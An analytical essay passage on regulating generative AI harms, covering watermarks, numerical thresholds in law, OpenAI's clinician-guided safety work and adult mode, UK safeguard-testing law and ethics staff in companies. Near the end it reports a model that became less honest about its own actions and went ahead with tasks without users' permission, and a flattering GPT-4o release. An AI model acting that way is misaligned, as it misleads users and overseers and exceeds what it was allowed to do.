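A mark also doesn't show whether content is true or acceptable. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and an honest charity can publish a marked illustration. A fake nude is still abuse even if it is correctly labelled. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that being transparent about such pictures "is not nearly enough".

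Machine-readable marks reach the public only if platforms read them and show a label. Gao and colleagues studied the published rules of 40 social media platforms in the spring of 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly covered AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules. Slaughter and May point out that the EU code gives limited assurance that marks will survive as content passes between platforms.

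### Do numbers in the law mislead?

In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) warn lawmakers against "technical proxies", measurable properties of a model that stand in for the harm a law is meant to prevent, such as benchmark scores or the amount of computing power used in training. They argue that these measures become outdated quickly as developers find more efficient methods, and that they cover some harmless systems and miss harmful ones. A compute threshold might cover a climate model but miss a small program that spreads falsehoods.

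Companies can work around rules that target a single technique. EU rules on genetically modified crops target recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. A labelling law that required only metadata could have a similar result, because a company could comply by attaching metadata that disappears when the file is first uploaded.

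China's pass mark has a related weakness. Suppose the 1,000 test questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, about 32 for each. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question about three risks, roughly 97 questions, and still score 90%. If two of the three were ethnic and religious discrimination, the model would pass despite giving discriminatory answers about the people the test ought to protect. A separate minimum score for each risk would fix this.

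Vague duties have failed too. X's duty to assess its risks did not prevent the Grok edits, and Ofcom's case was still undecided in early December. By contrast, a regulator can tell from two timestamps whether a platform missed a 48-hour deadline. Wang and Barocas accept that technical limits are easier to verify, treat companies more consistently and allow a regulator to act before anyone gets hurt.

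They would permit such limits under three conditions. It must be impractical to regulate uses and consequences, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harm. Fake nudes easily meet the second condition but not the first, because the EU has managed to ban the output without prescribing a technique.

But even when a law prohibits an outcome, showing whether a safeguard works can still require numbers. Wang and Barocas concede in a footnote that their complaint about covering too much or too little is about precise rules versus broad standards, which is a different distinction from whether a law mentions technology. The UK's gap came from a definition that contained no numbers.

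What the number measures matters more. The amount of computing power used to build a model becomes obsolete as a measure when a new method needs less of it. The share of abusive requests that succeed remains meaningful when methods change, because it measures what the product does to people. Developers can still train for a known test, so the regulator should keep some of the prompts secret and replace them regularly.

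Numerical thresholds probably belong in a document that a regulator can revise every year, under a statute that describes the harm. For watermarks on images, the document might require a detector to find 99% of them after a screenshot and a 20% crop, with no more than one false alarm in a million unmarked photographs. Companies would also need to know how a court would treat a pass. They would have less reason to pay for the test if passing counted for nothing in court, and little reason to fix a fault the test missed if passing settled the matter. A pass could instead create a presumption of compliance that lapses if the company learns of a fault and does not correct it.

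## How engineers work with ethicists, clinicians, lawyers and policymakers

Engineers can measure how many watermarks survive a screenshot, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 99% survival rate is good enough.

### What each profession can and cannot supply

The formula for when a filter should block content, p > F / (F + M), shows how engineers and their collaborators divide the work. Here p is the chance that the content breaks the policy, F is the harm of blocking content needlessly, and M is the harm of missing content that breaks the policy.

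Engineers supply the estimate p. They can also say how often it is wrong, whether it is worse in Hindi than in English, and what a better one would cost. They cannot get F or M from their measurements.

Ethicists work on F and M. They ask who suffers from each error and whether it makes sense to add the harms together. For example, it isn't obvious that annoyance to users, however many, could outweigh the harm a fake nude does to one woman. But ethicists disagree with one another, and they aren't elected. Few can change a product directly, though the philosopher Amanda Askell is the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

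Clinicians know how people in distress react to particular words, which engineers can't learn from a survey of the general public. But most of their experience comes from patients whose history they know and whom they can see again, while a chatbot often talks to strangers.

Lawyers tell engineers what the law requires or forbids, and how sure they are. Their answer sometimes overrides the formula, as with child abuse images, but it can also leave the main question open. For example, the EU's new ban would permit many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. A company's lawyers also work for the company, so their advice may protect it without protecting anyone else.

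Policymakers can decide how much each error matters to the public and make that decision binding on companies that would have chosen differently. They depend on the other professions for facts, and the companies they regulate hold many of those facts.

In practice the roles overlap. An engineer who tells annotators to flag anything doubtful has decided, probably without noticing, that missing a bad output is worse than blocking an acceptable one.

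### Clinicians and replies to people in distress

OpenAI described a collaboration with clinicians in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts, while others analysed or rated different models' replies or advised on the general approach.

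OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to follow the guides and changed the product, for example by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

The guides were necessary because there are too many conversations for clinicians to read. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users.

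OpenAI measured the result in three ways:

| Subject | Drop in bad replies, real use | Drop in bad replies, rated by clinicians | Good replies in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated test did. On psychosis and mania, bad replies fell by 39% in the clinicians' ratings and by 89% in the automated test, from 73% to 8%. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. But a model trained to follow a guide will also tend to do better when the grader uses the same guide than when a psychiatrist makes a judgement, so the clinicians' ratings are probably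 the safer estimate.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT had a similar rate of agreement, 73%, although their task was different. How far the clinicians' agreement exceeds chance depends on how common bad replies were, which OpenAI did not report in its announcement. With 74% agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if half the replies were bad and 0.19 if a fifth were.

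It also matters why they disagreed. Suppose that every reply really is either good or bad, and that each clinician judges it correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If clinicians disagree only because they make independent mistakes, agreement of 74% implies that each is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. OpenAI could then solve most of the problem by paying for more opinions. But clinicians may also disagree about what a chatbot should do. Some may think it should urge a suicidal person to call a helpline at once, while others think it should listen first. In that case, a larger panel would produce a more stable majority, but that wouldn't make the majority right.

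OpenAI did not compare the new model with one trained without the clinicians' help, so its figures don't show how much the clinicians contributed. OpenAI also describes reviews by clinicians but not by people who have been suicidal. Such people may object to caution that professionals approve of, as Stapleton and colleagues found when ChatGPT avoided the subject of suicide.

OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* announced new tests that simulate long conversations. It also reported that a court had coordinated several mental health lawsuits about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Judges may therefore have to decide whether some of ChatGPT's replies were acceptable, which the clinicians often disagreed about.

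### The advisory council and adult mode

Clinicians who rate a model's replies help with work the company has already decided to do, while an advisory council can also comment on whether to do it.

OpenAI introduced its eight-member council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. The members study subjects such as child development, psychiatry and how people use computers. They were to advise and ask questions, and OpenAI stated that it remained responsible for its decisions. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

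The council discussed the plan for ChatGPT's adult mode with OpenAI in January 2026 (NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases*). Its members unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach" (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*).

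An error rate supported the second warning. At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million could have opened erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is infallible. Both statements may be true, but they don't show that the industry standard is good enough for this purpose. A stricter age threshold would let fewer minors through but force more adults to prove their age.

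In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also played a part. OpenAI also said the feature was still coming. As of 6 September, the feature had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council may have contributed to the delay, but the order of events doesn't prove it. OpenAI kept working on the feature after the warning, and the faulty age checks would have been a good reason to wait even without a council.

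The advisers' influence is easier to see in ChatGPT's parental controls. Individual members helped OpenAI choose which controls to build first, and their comments shaped the messages parents receive if a teenager seems to be in distress. They were improving a feature OpenAI already wanted, and it is still unclear whether they can stop one.

### Permission to test for illegal images

The law sometimes prevents engineers from testing a safeguard directly. If a tester asks a model for child abuse images and the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image. To test safeguards against fake nudes of adults, an engineer can use photographs of consenting colleagues. Children cannot consent to this, which is partly why Creţu and colleagues tested their filters with pictures of a child wearing glasses.

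The UK Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. The government had already planned to let authorised people investigate AI tools made to generate child abuse images. In November 2025 it widened the plan to cover ordinary models, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The government said testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*).

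Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April, and its section on testing took effect on 29 June. The section lets a minister write regulations that create a legal defence for authorised testers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the minister must then authorise each tester. No such regulations appear to exist as of early December 2026, so a developer who ran the obvious test would still risk prosecution.

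The delay is understandable because the regulations have to settle difficult practical questions. The minister can attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees and withdraw permission, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. The government also planned a group of experts to keep the data secure, prevent leaks and support testers distressed by the images (PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025)). An engineer could design the secure computer, but supporting the testers requires a psychologist.

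A developer that tests its own model can fix faults before launch, but outsiders have to trust its account. A charity is more independent but may get access later than the developer does. The regulations could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to give their failure rates to an outside tester, who would repeat a sample of the attempts.

### A regulator that runs its own tests

In addition to getting information from X, Ofcom arranged its own audit of Grok. On 17 February 2026 it announced that its researchers would audit X and Grok during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*). The audit covered only Grok on X, because Ofcom had concluded two weeks earlier that it had no jurisdiction over xAI's standalone service.

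This kind of audit can fill a gap in the outside studies of Grok's pictures, because the auditor makes the request and so knows the prompt, the original photograph and whether the person in it agreed. The auditor can also change one detail at a time, such as whether the photograph shows a man or a woman.

But an auditor can't learn from its own accounts how many other people make abusive requests, which only X's records show. X also knew about the audit, so it had a reason to behave well for two months, though Ofcom could reduce this problem by repeating the tests without notice. The case is still open, so it is too soon to say what the audit contributed.

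### Engineers on standards bodies

Engineers also help write technical standards, some of which have legal consequences. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, run a joint committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission accepts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The specialists on the committee can therefore decide, through the definitions they agree on, what a vague word in the law means in practice.

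This gives companies a way to influence their own regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9% came from civil society. These figures don't show whether the companies got weaker rules. But most members work for firms that would have to pay for testing, which matters when they disagree about how much of it is "feasible".

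The usual reply, that a standard written without engineers from these companies would be unworkable, is a good argument for including them but not for giving them a majority. Committee work takes a lot of time, and members or their employers generally cover the cost, so a small charity may have to choose between attending meetings and doing its other work. Public funding for members from such groups would be a cheap remedy.

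Outside groups can help engineers notice possible harms. Companies such as Adobe and Microsoft founded C2PA, the coalition behind signed provenance records, together with the BBC. WITNESS, an outside organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, worked on C2PA's assessment of possible harms. An engineer might see an author's name as useful evidence of where a video came from, but it could lead to the arrest of somebody who has filmed police violence. The C2PA specification does not require creators to reveal their identity.

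### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Many technology companies employ people to raise ethical problems with their products. Researchers have studied these employees mainly by interviewing them.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, the employees responsible for bringing ethics into a company's work. They found that these employees had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that the cleverest people, usually engineers, can solve ethical problems without much outside help; that the solution will be a piece of technology; and that a company can act ethically only as far as the market permits. An ethics owner can propose a checklist or a new tool without challenging these beliefs, but has to argue against all of them to propose that the company abandon a profitable product.

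Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) reached a more practical diagnosis in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, from about 25 interviews. They describe ethics workers as entrepreneurs who have to persuade other teams to cooperate. These workers faced several obstacles:

- Product teams cared most about launch dates, so an ethical concern looked like a cause of delay.
- Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to measure.
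- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on.

As a result, the company's stated principles often had little connection with what its teams did. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how different professions cooperate on AI fairness, through interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies. Where companies gave this work little time or money, staff often attached it to something the company already required, such as a privacy review, or expressed fairness as a number because engineers trusted numbers. Many worried that these tactics compromised the work. A privacy review, for instance, covers whether a company may use certain data, so a chatbot that insults Hindus could still pass.

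Engineers have the same difficulty. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because the company had reasons to continue. Training engineers to recognise ethical problems would not have helped much, since they had already recognised them.

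Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners about what makes companies give such work a higher priority. They found conflicting accounts and no strategy that always worked.

These studies rely on small groups of people who agreed to talk, and those who had lost arguments may have been more willing to. None compares similar companies with strong and weak ethics teams, so they can't show that a stronger team leads to fewer offensive outputs. But they all found that a lack of authority limits ethics staff more than a lack of good advice does, and OpenAI's advisory council fits this pattern.

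### Treating social problems as technical ones

A broader criticism is that engineers misunderstand what kind of problem they have. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps for people who try to build fairness into software. Their examples include tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but each trap also applies to generative AI:

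| Trap | What goes wrong | Example from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Engineers model the software but not the people around it | A filter scores a fake nude, but nobody plans for how pupils will pass it round a school |
| Portability | A tool built for one setting moves to another | A filter trained on American English judges jokes in Hindi |
| Formalism | A formula replaces an idea that people dispute | A limit on exposed skin stands in for consent |
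| Ripple effect | The tool changes how people behave | Once most AI pictures have a mark, people trust unmarked fakes more |
| Solutionism | Technology isn't the best answer | A school needs rules and support for victims more than a better detector |

Curtis, Iyer and colleagues similarly argue in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* that software for combining people's preferences cannot determine whose preferences count, how to measure them or how to combine them. For example, when the group-aware consensus score was used to draft rules with the public, somebody still had to decide that only US adults would vote and that a score of 0.723 was enough.

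These are strong objections to relying on technical fixes alone, but they don't show that engineers should stop building them. X's restrictions of 14 January had gaps, yet they reduced the public abuse within days, which a discussion about consent would not have done. Selbst and colleagues also accept technical work, but they want designers to ask first whether technology suits the problem, and then to include the people and institutions around it in the design.

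Formalism, or reducing a social judgment to a number, is the hardest trap to avoid because a filter needs a number to act on. Engineers can at least write down for reviewers what the number leaves out. For example, a measure of exposed skin doesn't account for pose or consent.

### Publicity, and experts in place of the public

Another objection is that companies consult ethicists mainly to look responsible. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later after employees objected to one of its members. OpenAI also invited suspicion in October 2025 when it introduced a council on well-being and announced plans to allow erotica on the same day. Curtis and colleagues describe a related risk, "democracy washing", in which companies hold public consultations without giving participants real power.

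Even a council set up for publicity can embarrass the company that appointed it. The unanimous warning about adult mode became public only because somebody told a newspaper, and OpenAI then had to answer questions about its age checks. A company that wants people to take its council seriously should let the members publish their advice, and should publish its own reasons for following or rejecting it.

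Another criticism is that experts make decisions that belong to the public. In *To Reckon with Generative AI, Make It a Public Problem*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mike Ananny applies the philosopher John Dewey's idea that a problem is public when its indirect consequences need collective attention. Ananny argues that generative AI is such a problem because people increasingly use it to tell stories and understand the world, so society should not leave it to companies or to technologists who appoint themselves its guardians.

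Adult mode shows why this is difficult. Many participants in OpenAI's public study wanted erotica for consenting adults, but the expert council unanimously warned of the dangers. The two groups were partly answering different questions. The participants were considering what adults may read, while the council knew that age checks had failed and that some people had become attached to chatbots.

Experts can't decide on their own how much risk adults may take, but the public needs their evidence to judge the risks. Experts could sensibly estimate how many minors would get in and how many users would become dependent, then present the estimates to a panel of ordinary people, who would say what they would accept. The clinicians' disagreements about replies also seem to involve both evidence and values. More research may settle what a reply will do to a patient, but other people have as much right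 as clinicians to an opinion on how far a chatbot should respect a patient's wishes.

### Practices the evidence favours

No experiment compares these ways of working, but the evidence from interviews and a few well-documented cases favours some practices over others.

Advisers have more influence if a company involves them before it commits to a product. Altman announced adult mode about three months before the council's January meeting. By then, reversing the decision would have embarrassed the company and disappointed customers. A company could instead ask its advisers to review a short written plan before engineers start work. The plan should list who might suffer from the product without using it, because customer satisfaction tests won't include those people.

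Somebody also needs the power to delay a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Neither fault concerns offensive content, but the case shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release over a safety problem.

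OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers were uneasy about it, but it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A failed test is harder to dismiss than a tester's unease, which fits what Ali and colleagues heard about companies that respond to metrics. Since GPT-4o's release, OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, so it now measures a concern that psychologists raised.

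A company that delays a feature should also set conditions for ending the delay. OpenAI has postponed adult mode without saying publicly what would have to improve. It could have announced, for example, that it would launch the feature once its age checks mistook fewer than 1% of minors for adults and the council had reviewed a trial. Adults who want the feature would then know what had to happen before launch, and the company would find it harder to drop the safeguards quietly.

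Shared test sets are probably the best way to keep expert advice in use. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI helped write tests that the company runs on new models before release, so it still uses their judgement after their work with it ends. For each test case, a company could record the prompt, the reply, each expert's rating and the reason for it. A lawyer could add whether the reply is legal in each country where the product is available, and people from the groups most affected could rate it too.

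If nearly all the experts agree on a case, it could become a condition for launch. Cases that split them should go to whoever decides the policy, along with the experts' reasons. The review takes a modest amount of time. If three clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 cases, they will work 250 hours in total.

Companies would gain more from such tests if they shared them. Each company mostly writes its own, so a regulator can't easily tell whether one chatbot handles suicidal users better than another. A neutral body could hold a common set and keep some of the cases secret. With child abuse images, even the test outputs are illegal, so only authorised testers could run the tests, but they could publish failure rates without releasing any images.
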